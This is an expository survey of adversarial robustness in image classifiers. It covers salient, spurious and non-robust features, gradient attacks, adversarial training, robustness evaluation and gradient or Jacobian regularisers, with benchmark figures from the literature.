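# Regularisation and ensembles as defences that steer neural networks toward salient features

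## Salient, spurious and non-robust features

An image classifier is a neural network that turns the pixel values of a picture into a score for each of several labels. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower a loss, which measures how badly the scores fit the correct labels. The usual loss does not depend on which patterns in the picture produced the scores. Using any pattern that predicts the label will lower it, so networks often classify by patterns that people would not count as part of the object. Researchers have tried to change this with regularisers, which are extra terms in the loss that penalise some property of the model, and with ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models or of several parts of one model.

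A network could use at least three kinds of evidence to correctly label a photograph of a gull on a lake as "water bird". One is the shape of the bird. Another is the water, which lies behind most water birds in most photo collections. There may also be a faint pattern in the pixel values, too weak for a person to see, that is more common in pictures of water birds than in other pictures. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found that standard image collections contain patterns that people cannot perceive and that predict the label well. Ordinary training does not favour a bill or a wing over such a pattern if both predict the label equally well.

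### Definitions

A salient feature is a pattern that belongs to the thing the label names, such as the gull's bill. Papers that work with annotated data usually call it a core feature. A spurious feature, such as the water, predicts the label in the training data but does not belong to the thing named. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) define core features as those that are always part of the object's definition, and spurious features as those that only tend to occur alongside the object, as fingers do in pictures of the class "band aid". The same pattern can be core for one label and spurious for another. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) note that water is spurious for "otter" but not for "lakeshore", and that a flower is core for "daisy" but spurious for "monarch butterfly".

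Spurious features can also be defined statistically. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) splits the input into a core part, whose distribution for a given label is the same in training and testing, and a spurious part, whose distribution for a given label changes. This definition usually agrees with the one based on meaning, but not always. If every water bird sits on water in both the training and test pictures, the water is still spurious by meaning but not by the statistical definition, because its distribution for that label hasn't changed.

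A non-robust feature is a pattern that predicts the label but whose prediction a very small perturbation can reverse. Ilyas and colleagues make this exact for a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It is useful if it correlates with the label on average (E stands for the average over the data):

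E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change δ that an attacker can pick from a set Δ of allowed changes:

E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature is non-robust if its worst-case correlation falls below zero, meaning that an attacker can turn it, on average, into evidence for the wrong label. Whether a feature is robust depends on Δ, because a pattern that withstands tiny changes may not withstand slightly larger ones. The definition applies wherever the pattern lies, whether on the bird, on the water or across the whole picture.

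Whether a feature belongs to the object and whether a small change can reverse it are separate questions, and all four combinations of answers are possible. The examples below, for the label "water bird", are illustrative.

| | A small perturbation leaves it intact | A small perturbation can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Core | The outline of the body and bill | Fine barring in the plumage, only a few brightness steps deep |
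| Spurious | A broad stretch of water behind the bird | A slight colour cast from the camera that took most of the sea-bird pictures |

Authors often use "spurious" for both properties. *Natural Jammers* (2026) describes a prevailing view of non-robust features as "spurious shortcuts". *Explainability-Guided Defense* (2026) calls a feature spurious if it is irrelevant to the class, if the output is too sensitive to it, or if its measured importance is unstable, so a feature on the wing of the bird being classified could qualify. Conversely, *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) includes attributes that merely accompany a label among "non-robust" ones. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a 2024 survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues, names reliance on spurious correlations as a major cause of both failures on shifted data and vulnerability to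 attack. That may be right for some features, but readers may infer that fixing one problem will fix the other, which does not follow from the definitions.

### Input gradients and adversarial examples

Much of the work on both problems starts from the input gradient, which is the derivative of the loss, or of one of the network's scores, with respect to each input value. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has three colour channels per pixel, so its input gradient contains 3,072 numbers. Each measures how fast the loss would rise if the corresponding input value rose slightly. The gradient drawn as an image is called a saliency map. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced this technique to highlight the areas of a picture that matter for a given class. The map marks the pixels to which the output is sensitive, and despite the map's name, these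 may well belong to a spurious feature, such as water, rather than a salient one.

An attacker can use the same gradient to create an adversarial example, an input changed slightly and deliberately so that the model misclassifies it. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the maximum size of the change, and a norm is the rule for measuring that size. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single input value, while the l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common l-infinity budget is 8/255, which lets every value change by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

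The norms allow quite different attacks. Changing every value in a 32-by-32 picture by 8/255 gives an l2 length of about 1.74. A common l2 limit is 0.5, within which an attacker could change every value by about 2.3/255 or change a single value by half its full range.

The simplest attack takes one step. The fast gradient sign method moves each value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(input gradient of the loss)

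The loss then rises by approximately ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. With thousands of input values, changes too small to see can add up to a large increase in the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this process in smaller steps, recomputes the gradient each time, and brings the picture back within the allowed limit whenever a step exceeds it.

An adversarial example made against one model often fools another, which is called transferability. Ilyas and colleagues argue that two models with similar training data probably learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses such a feature fools both. Some adversarial examples do not directly exploit non-robust features, so this explanation does not cover them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them "adversarial bugs".

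### Adversarial training, regularisers and ensembles

Adversarial training is the standard defence, and the one against which people compare most others. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and S for the set of perturbations within the budget. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. Because the weights keep changing, each training step runs PGD afresh against the current network, replaces the original pictures with the perturbed ones under their correct labels, and updates the weights. If the inner maximum were exact and the resulting loss close to zero, no perturbation in S could fool the network on the training data.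 PGD only approximates that maximum, so the guarantee holds in principle but experimenters have to test it in practice.

A regulariser leaves the training pictures alone and adds a penalty R, with a weight λ that sets its strength:

minimise over θ: E[ L(θ, x, y) + λ · R(θ, x, y) ]

The most familiar regulariser penalises the sum of the squared weights. Others penalise large input gradients, or any input gradient in regions where a person has marked no object. The choice of regulariser determines which patterns the network is discouraged from using, but it does not guarantee that the patterns the network uses instead will be salient.

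An ensemble usually averages the probabilities that its models assign to each label. If three models give "water bird" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the ensemble gives 0.6. Other schemes average the raw scores or take a majority vote. Averaging helps when the models make different mistakes, but it does little if they have all learnt to rely on the water in the background. Adversarial attacks pose a similar problem, known as transferability, because a perturbation that fools one model will probably fool several. An attacker who has the weights can also treat the ensemble as one large network and follow the gradient of its averaged output.

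### Measuring resistance to attack

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack, norm and budget. It is usually measured on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as ship, frog and bird. *Auto-ART* (2026) took ten models from the public ranking RobustBench, and their robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 range from 43.21% to 70.69% at an l-infinity budget of 8/255. Robust models are also less accurate on clean pictures. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust models at that budget with ordinarily trained networks of the same architecture, and none of the robust models had higher clean accuracy. In directly matched pairs, the gap was 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points.

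A measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, because it counts the pictures on which a particular attack failed, and a better attack might succeed on some of them. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed how loose this bound can be using AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and maximise different losses, FAB, and Square Attack, which queries the model's outputs and uses no gradients. On more than 50 models from 35 papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but two cases, and for 13 models the reduction was more than 10%. AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and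 tests on a quarter of the pictures, and its figures are about half a point above RobustBench's.

One common reason for inflated robustness figures is gradient masking, where adversarial examples still exist but the defence's gradients no longer lead to them. Scaling alone can cause this. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant leaves every decision unchanged, but it brings the probability of the predicted label so close to 1 that the gradient of the standard loss rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was zero in almost every entry. Dividing its scores by a constant was enough to make PGD effective again.

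Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Adversarial training, also among the nine, did not mask gradients. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their attacks, close to the 46% that Mądry and colleagues had reported. Athalye and colleagues also list four warning signs of masked gradients: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, an attacker without access to the weights does better than one with access, random search finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, or unlimited perturbations do not bring accuracy down to zero.

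An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence under test. If a defence first passes the picture through a filter that barely changes it but has no usable derivative, the attacker can run the filter as normal and ignore it when computing gradients. If a defence adds randomness, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. By 2020 most papers proposing defences included some kind of adaptive attack, but these evaluations were inadequate. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen published defences, nearly all with adaptive evaluations, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Croce and Hein themselves present AutoAttack as a minimal test. A good AutoAttack score is therefore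 weaker evidence for an unusual defence than for plain adversarial training, which has survived years of tailored attacks.

### Measuring reliance on spurious features

To test whether a network uses the lake in the background to classify gulls, experimenters change or break the link between the object and its surroundings. None of these attacks reveals that kind of reliance on the background.

Waterbirds is the most common test. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water or land. In the training set, 95% of water birds appear over water and 95% of land birds over land. Label and background together define four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model is least accurate. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show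 water birds on land. The reported average weights each group by its share of the training set, so a model that misclassified every water bird on land would lose only about 1.2 points. An ordinarily trained network reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on its worst group.

Worst-group accuracy requires someone to name the spurious feature in advance, and it can miss variation inside a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of bird species within the minority group, and the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods dropped notably.

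Background swaps apply the same idea to a trained network without needing groups in the training data. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) pasted objects from nine broad classes onto backgrounds taken from other pictures of either the same class or a random class. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between these two sets. Both sets contain the same traces of cutting and pasting, so the gap isolates the effect of a misleading background. It was 6 to 14 points for networks trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection with 1,000 classes, and 13 to 22 points for networks trained on the nine classes alone. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) instead places the object on plain black, plain white or random noise. This removes all background cues, but the resulting pictures are unlike anything in ordinary training data, so a fall in accuracy could be due to the unfamiliar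 pictures as much as the missing background.

Singla and Feizi avoid blacked-out regions for this reason and add noise instead, confined to the object or to its surroundings. Their dataset, Salient ImageNet, supplies the masks. They took an adversarially trained network, picked the five internal units that contributed most to each of 232 ImageNet classes, and asked crowd workers whether each unit responded to the main object or to something else. Workers judged 160 of the 1,160 units spurious. The places where a unit responds then serve as a mask m, with values between 0 and 1, and the test picture is

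x + σ · (z × m)

where z is random noise, σ sets its strength, and the multiplication is pixel by pixel. For the class "drake", a male duck, a standard network had a clean accuracy of 95.4%. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, cost it at least 41.5 points, while the same noise on regions like the bird's head cost at most 4.6. Wang and colleagues later extended the annotation to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious features among 5,000.

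Noise tests must account for differences in how well models tolerate noise in general, as adversarially trained models differ in this respect. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, therefore subtract the accuracy lost to noise on the object from the accuracy lost to noise on the background, and adjust the result for the model's overall tolerance. The masks are also incomplete, since they cover only features that the annotated network had learnt and that workers could recognise and locate. They may miss a spurious cue with no location, such as a person's gender.

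Moayeri and colleagues also found that adversarial training can make a network rely more on backgrounds, so high robust accuracy cannot replace any of these tests. Each regulariser and ensemble should be assessed for whether it makes a network rely less on patterns that a small change can reverse, less on patterns that do not belong to the object, or less on one kind but more on the other.

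## What adversarial training does to the features a network uses

Nothing in the formula for adversarial training refers to features. The most influential explanation of how it nevertheless changes the patterns a network relies on comes from Ilyas and colleagues, and it builds on their definitions of useful, robustly useful and non-robust features. They treat a classifier as a weighted vote:

C(x) = sign( b + Σ w_f · f(x) )

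Here w_f is the weight of feature f, and b is a constant. Ordinary training gives weight to any useful feature, robust or not. In adversarial training, the attack reverses the non-robust features before each update, so any weight on them raises the loss. The network should end up relying mostly on features that the attack cannot reverse.

Ilyas and colleagues work this out for a simple case, in which each of two classes follows a normal distribution, with means μ and −μ and the same variances. If the input values are independent, the best ordinary classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance. Adversarial training with a small l2 budget leaves the means alone but acts as if each variance s were larger:

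s_r = s/2 + 1/λ + √( s/λ + s²/4 )

The term 1/λ grows with the adversary's budget. Suppose that input A has mean 1 and variance 1, while input B has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. Both separate the classes equally well, but moving from the class average to the midpoint between the classes takes a change of 1 in A and only 0.1 in B. Ordinary training gives B ten times the weight of A. Adversarial training with 1/λ = 0.1 makes the classifier rely much less on B, with weights of 0.84 for A and 0.73 for B.

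### Rebuilt pictures and relabelled pictures

Real photographs are not labelled with their features, so Ilyas and colleagues separated robust from non-robust features indirectly, by making two kinds of altered training set. The idea that adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the data comes from these experiments.

To make the rebuilt pictures, they first adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with an l2 budget of 0.5. The last layer before the scores turns each picture x into a list of numbers g(x), the features the robust network uses. For each training picture x, they altered another, randomly chosen training picture over 1,000 gradient steps until its features were close to g(x). They gave the result x's label. Because they chose the starting picture without regard to that label, whatever remains of it should not help to predict the label,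 and only the robust network's features should.

They then trained a new network on the rebuilt pictures in the ordinary way, with no attacks, and tested it on the original test photographs. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the features of an ordinarily trained network.

| Training method and pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, l2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, l2 budget 0.5 |
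|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, rebuilt from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The control shows that rebuilding pictures does not produce robustness by itself. Attacks of up to 2,500 steps lowered the robust accuracy by no more than 2 points, so gradient masking is an unlikely explanation. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that vulnerability is partly a property of the dataset. But at the larger budget, the network trained on rebuilt pictures was less than a third as accurate as the adversarially trained network.

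Ilyas and colleagues also used relabelled pictures to test whether non-robust features alone are enough to classify real photographs. They chose a wrong class for each training picture, perturbed the picture within an l2 budget of 0.5 until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and stored it under the wrong label. To a person, the training set looks entirely mislabelled. Yet when the wrong classes were chosen at random, a new network trained only on these pictures correctly classified 63.3% of the original test photographs, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

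Robust features could have contributed to that result, since the perturbations might also have shifted them slightly towards the new label. A second version addresses this objection by giving each class the label of the next class in the list, so every frog became a "horse". A frog's visible shape then predicts "horse" throughout training, so a network relying on shape would get the test frogs wrong. Accuracy on the correctly labelled test set was still 43.7%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with shifted labels.

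These experiments are also relevant to ensembles. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on relabelled pictures made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learnt most from these pictures, as one would expect if adversarial examples transfer because networks share non-robust features.

### Why rebuilt pictures cannot replace adversarial training

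*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on the relabelled pictures again worked on real photographs, with 62.0% accuracy for random labels and 33.4% for shifted ones. Ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures gave robustness only against small perturbations. Robust accuracy was 42.2% at an l-infinity budget of 3/255, compared with 3.7% for a network trained on the original pictures. At 8/255 it fell to 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training.

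Part of the difference from the original result is the budget. A perturbation of 8/255 can have more than three times the l2 length that Ilyas and colleagues allowed. But the adversarially trained network faced the same attack, so budget does not explain the gap between 2.0% and 61.6%. (The attack was 100 steps of PGD towards a chosen wrong class, which is weaker than AutoAttack, so these figures are not comparable with RobustBench's.)

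One possible explanation is that rebuilt pictures protect against attacks on non-robust features but not against adversarial bugs, the blind spots of one particular network. To check this, the study measured how each successful attack affected four other networks of the same design, trained in the same way from different random starting weights:

score = D( average output on x, average output on x′ ) / typical D between clean pictures of the two labels

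D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. A score near 1 means that the perturbation also changed the other networks' predictions, which suggests that it altered a pattern in the data, while a score near 0 suggests a bug.

The measure assumes that separately trained networks learn similar patterns, and according to the study, bugs and feature-based attacks probably lie on a continuum. Two checks support the measure, though. In the first, a new network learned almost nothing from relabelled pictures with perturbations designed not to transfer, reaching test accuracies of 11.3% and 7.8%. In the second, random flips, crops and colour changes restored the original label for 85.7% of these non-transferring examples, compared with 4.5% of ordinary adversarial examples.

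For an ordinary network, 64.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 at a budget of 1/255, but only 0.2% did at 8/255. Bugs are therefore mostly a problem at very small budgets. Attacks on the network trained on rebuilt pictures also mostly used features, with only 9.6% scoring below 0.1 at 8/255. The non-robust features had returned, and when the experimenters rebuilt pictures again from this network's own features, the results resembled those made from an ordinary network.

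Their explanation is that robust features themselves contain useful non-robust ones, which a new network can learn again unless something during training discourages it. If that is right, it weakens the claim that robustness can come from the data alone and suggests that training itself has to discourage non-robust features, as adversarial training and regularisers do.

The study also estimated that altering the features themselves takes a perturbation of about 3/255 on average for an ordinary network and 13/255 for an adversarially trained one. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which perturbs the weights instead of the images during training, left the average at 3/255 but raised robust accuracy at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%, mainly by removing bugs. Higher robust accuracy against tiny perturbations is therefore weak evidence that a network has learnt different features.

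### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose an explanation of how a network stores its features and why adversarial training would change how many it keeps. Superposition means storing more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. A layer of 20 units can give 20 features fully independent directions. It can hold 100 features if each is rarely active, but their directions then overlap, so activating one also slightly activates others, an effect Gorton and Lewis call interference.

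When few features are active at once, interference stays small and the network can suppress it, but an attacker can activate many features together. If a target feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others, raising one of those by 0.05 adds only 0.005 to the target, but raising all 50 adds 0.25. The attack may involve features unrelated to either label, which would explain why adversarial perturbations look like noise. In the account of Ilyas and colleagues, by contrast, the perturbation reverses patterns that predict the label.

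Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in toy models that compress 100 input features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them:

h = W·x, x′ = ReLU( Wᵀ·h + b )

When features were rarer, the models used more superposition. They also became more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, with one exception where features paired up in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and the ordinary models had about twice as much interference as the adversarially trained ones.

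The evidence from real networks is less direct, because no one can count their features exactly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, small networks that represent a layer's activity with a few entries from a large learnt dictionary. The autoencoders represented activity in adversarially trained ImageNet networks more accurately than in ordinary ones, which is consistent with less superposition. Adversarial images made with PGD activated about 351 dictionary entries in the last stage of the network, compared with 126 for clean images. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in a real network, so they cannot tell how much of its vulnerability superposition causes.

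Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects the two accounts. Using the same kind of toy model, Elimadi multiplied the values of 30 features, labelled robust, by 6 and those of the other 70, labelled non-robust, by 0.2. The models were then trained on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs, at four levels of sparsity (the probability that a feature is zero) from 0.78 to 0.90. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at every level, while ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels. On this account, adversarial training reduces superposition because it leaves fewer features to store.

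The exact match is less impressive than it sounds, because the attack's budget was several times larger than any non-robust feature. The budget was a tenth of the average input length, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4 with these settings, while no non-robust feature could exceed 0.2. The models also reconstruct inputs rather than classify them, so there is no label for a feature to predict, and "non-robust" here means faint. Elimadi acknowledges that the definition is an approximation and that results can depend on the chosen amplitudes. The experiment clearly shows that adversarial training can discard features that ordinary training keeps, but whether it does so as cleanly in a real image classifier is still open.

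In all these experiments, whether a network keeps using a feature depends on how easily a perturbation can reverse it, not on whether the feature belongs to the object. Adversarial training often makes a network's saliency maps look more like the object. But a network that stops using fragile details of a bird's plumage may also rely more on the water behind the bird, consistent with the increased use of backgrounds that Moayeri and colleagues found.

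### The current record

The best results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 still come from adversarial training. In April 2026 the top network on RobustBench was one from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. In the same ranking, the network of Mądry and colleagues has 44.04% robust accuracy and an ordinarily trained network has 0.0%. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a survey from October 2026, still gives the leading figure, rounded to 74%, as the state of the art.

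The literature contains two higher figures. MeanSparse, an add-on that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, and *VanillaBench* lists it as the most robust model. RobustBench lowers this to 73.10%, because an attack that bypassed the add-on when computing gradients was more successful. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97%, with 95.76% clean accuracy, for an adversarially trained vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. RobustBench does not list this model, but 74.97% is the best AutoAttack result here that no stronger attack has lowered.

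All of RobustBench's top ten entries use adversarial training. Six are adversarially trained networks, two add MeanSparse to such a network, and two are ensembles that combine an adversarially trained network with a less robust but more accurate one. The ensembles reach about 95.2% clean accuracy, with robust accuracies of 69.71% and 68.06%.

All ten also depend on between 20 million and 300 million synthetic pictures. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that adversarial training needs so much data because each picture contains less usable information once a network can no longer use non-robust features. When Wu and colleagues trained a smaller transformer on the original CIFAR-10 pictures alone, it had 56.85% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. With nine synthetic pictures for every original one, it had 73.77%, and clean accuracy rose from 77.16% to 94.40%.

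The synthetic pictures come from diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also used the internal representations of such a model as an extra training signal. This raised one network's robust accuracy from 67.31% to 67.86% and its clean accuracy from 92.44% to 93.17%. These gains are modest and still depend on adversarial training.

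### The costs in accuracy and computing

If non-robust features help to classify ordinary photographs, a network that stops using them should lose some clean accuracy. Across 98 robust CIFAR-10 models at a perturbation budget of 8/255, *VanillaBench* found an average loss of 7.59 percentage points against ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, and 12.01 points against the best ordinary model. The same comparison by architecture gave an average loss of 17.47 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 8.52 points on ImageNet at the smaller budget of 4/255. These figures may understate how much accuracy is lost to robustness itself, since many robust models were trained on millions of synthetic pictures that the ordinary networks lacked. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models lose less than average but are still 5.85 points behind the best ordinary model.

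Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into running an attack at every training step. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, the usual ten-step attack makes each training step take about nine times as much computation as in ordinary training. Training their best network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, even though the pictures were only 32 by 32 pixels. Wu and colleagues ran 3.18 training steps per second, with 1,024 pictures in each, on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. At that speed, their 10,000 passes over a CIFAR-sized training set would take about 43 hours.

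More computing power will not easily close the remaining gap. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to results from networks and datasets of many sizes and predicted that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. People also score about 90% on the attacked pictures, because some perturbations change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits. Reaching that level with current methods would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, about a billion times as many as their record network needed.

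Training with a faster attack can work nearly as well against small perturbations but fail against larger ones. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared ten-step PGD training with N-FGSM, which adds random noise and then takes a single gradient step. On CIFAR-100 with perturbations of up to 8/255, a small network had 22.68% robust accuracy with single-step training and 23.78% with ten-step training. At 32/255, robust accuracy fell to 0.00% with single-step training and 4.13% with ten-step training. A regulariser that limited the effect of small input changes without a long attack at every training step would avoid much of this computation.

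## Regularisers that limit how much a small change moves the output

The input gradient is the natural quantity for such a regulariser to penalise, because its size determines, to a first approximation, how much damage the best attack can do.

### From attacks to gradient penalties

For a small change δ, the new loss is roughly the old loss plus a sum over all the input values, in which each change is multiplied by the matching entry of the input gradient g:

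L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ

With an l-infinity budget, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes this sum as large as possible and adds ε times the l1 norm of g, the sum of its absolute entries. An attacker with an l2 budget does best by moving along the gradient itself, which adds ε times its l2 length. The general rule uses the dual norm, written ‖g‖\*, which is the largest value that g · δ can take when δ has norm 1:

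max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε · ‖g‖\*

The inner maximisation of adversarial training approximately equals the ordinary loss plus a gradient penalty whose strength is the attacker's budget. Penalising the gradient should therefore have roughly the same effect as training on attacked pictures.

Suppose a 32-by-32 colour picture has a gradient of 0.01 at each of its 3,072 input values. The gradient's l1 norm is then 30.72, and an l-infinity attack at 8/255 raises the loss by about 0.96. With the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, that would cut a probability of 0.9 to about 0.34. If a gradient with the same l2 norm, 0.55, were concentrated on a single input value, the same attack would raise the loss by only 0.017. With the spread-out gradient, random noise that moves every value up or down by 8/255 also typically changes the loss by only about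 0.017, because most of the effects cancel.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, proved that training on an equal mix of clean and attacked pictures amounts, to first order, to adding a penalty of ε/2 times the dual norm of the loss gradient. They then trained small CIFAR-10 networks with gradient penalties, one-step attacks and seven-step PGD, at many strengths. Networks with the same clean accuracy were about equally vulnerable, whichever method was used. Using the l1 or the l2 norm in the penalty also made little difference, because the two norms rose and fell together in these networks. But the test attacks changed each value by at most 0.5% of its range (about 1.3/255), a sixth of the usual budget, and the first-order approximation is most accurate for small changes.

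They also found that gradients stayed much larger on test pictures than on training pictures. A penalty acts only on the training pictures, so a small gradient there does not guarantee a small one elsewhere.

### Where the approximation fails

The approximation treats the loss as a straight line. Suppose the loss is flat for changes up to 1/255 and then rises at a rate of 100 per unit. The gradient at the original picture is zero, so the penalty is too, yet a change of 8/255 raises the loss by 2.7. A one-step attack has no gradient to follow, and neither does PGD if it starts exactly at the original picture.

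A ReLU unit outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged, so the output of a network with ReLU units consists of linear pieces that meet at kinks. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, warn that the loss of such a network can rise steeply close to a picture where the gradient is small. PGD may then miss the adversarial examples. This is a form of gradient masking, and a gradient penalty could encourage it.

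Finlay and Oberman worked out what else a network needs besides a small gradient. Let m(x) be the margin, meaning the output for the correct label minus the highest output for any other label. Let ω(ε) be the largest error that the straight-line approximation makes for changes of size up to ε. No attack within the budget can succeed if

m(x) ≥ ε · ‖∇m(x)‖\* + ω(ε)

where ∇m(x) is the gradient of the margin with respect to the input. Making all outputs nearly equal would shrink the gradient, but it would shrink the margin as well and gain nothing. For a smooth network, the error term grows with the square of the budget. Doubling the budget doubles the gradient term but quadruples the error term, so a small gradient gives less protection against larger attacks. In practice ω can only be estimated, which means that the condition is not a strict guarantee.

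One-step adversarial training relies on the same straight-line approximation. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) trained CIFAR-10 networks on FGSM attacks and tested them with AutoAttack. Robust accuracy was 74.72% at a budget of 2/255 and 61.58% at 4/255. At 8/255 it was 0.00%, although clean accuracy was still 84.89%.

### Penalties on the gradient and the Jacobian

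Gradient penalties are older than the study of adversarial examples. Drucker and LeCun introduced one in the early 1990s, under the name double backpropagation, to improve accuracy on new data. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested it as a defence, with this loss:

L(x) + λ · (l2 length of g)²

Each training step has to compute the input gradient and then differentiate it with respect to the weights. On three datasets of small digit and letter images, the penalised networks resisted FGSM examples made against other networks. They generally did better than FGSM-trained networks when the perturbations were larger than those used in FGSM training. But they seemed vulnerable to attacks that used their own gradients, and the accuracy tests used only one-step attacks. By current standards, these results are mainly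 of historical interest.

Finlay and Oberman made the penalty cheaper by avoiding the second differentiation. They take a small step h along the gradient's direction d, scaled to length one, and measure how much the loss changes:

(l2 length of g)² ≈ ( (L(x + h·d) − L(x)) / h )²

Training on ImageNet took 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards, only 50% longer than ordinary training. The resulting networks were reportedly competitive with adversarially trained ones, and the tests included gradient-free attacks to check for gradient masking.

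The gradient of the loss has a drawback as a target for a penalty. It is a combination of the gradients of the individual scores, weighted by the errors in the predicted probabilities. When the network gives the correct label a probability close to 1, those errors almost vanish, and the loss gradient vanishes with them however sensitive the scores are. An alternative is to penalise the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every score z_k with respect to every input value x_d. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, used its Frobenius norm:

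‖J‖_F = √( sum over all k and d of (∂z_k/∂x_d)² )

They showed that, to first order, the l2 length of the smallest successful attack is at least

(smallest gap between the correct score and another score) / ( √2 · ‖J‖_F )

With a gap of 5 and a norm of 5, an attacker would need a change of at least 0.71. The ordinary loss widens the gap while the penalty shrinks the norm.

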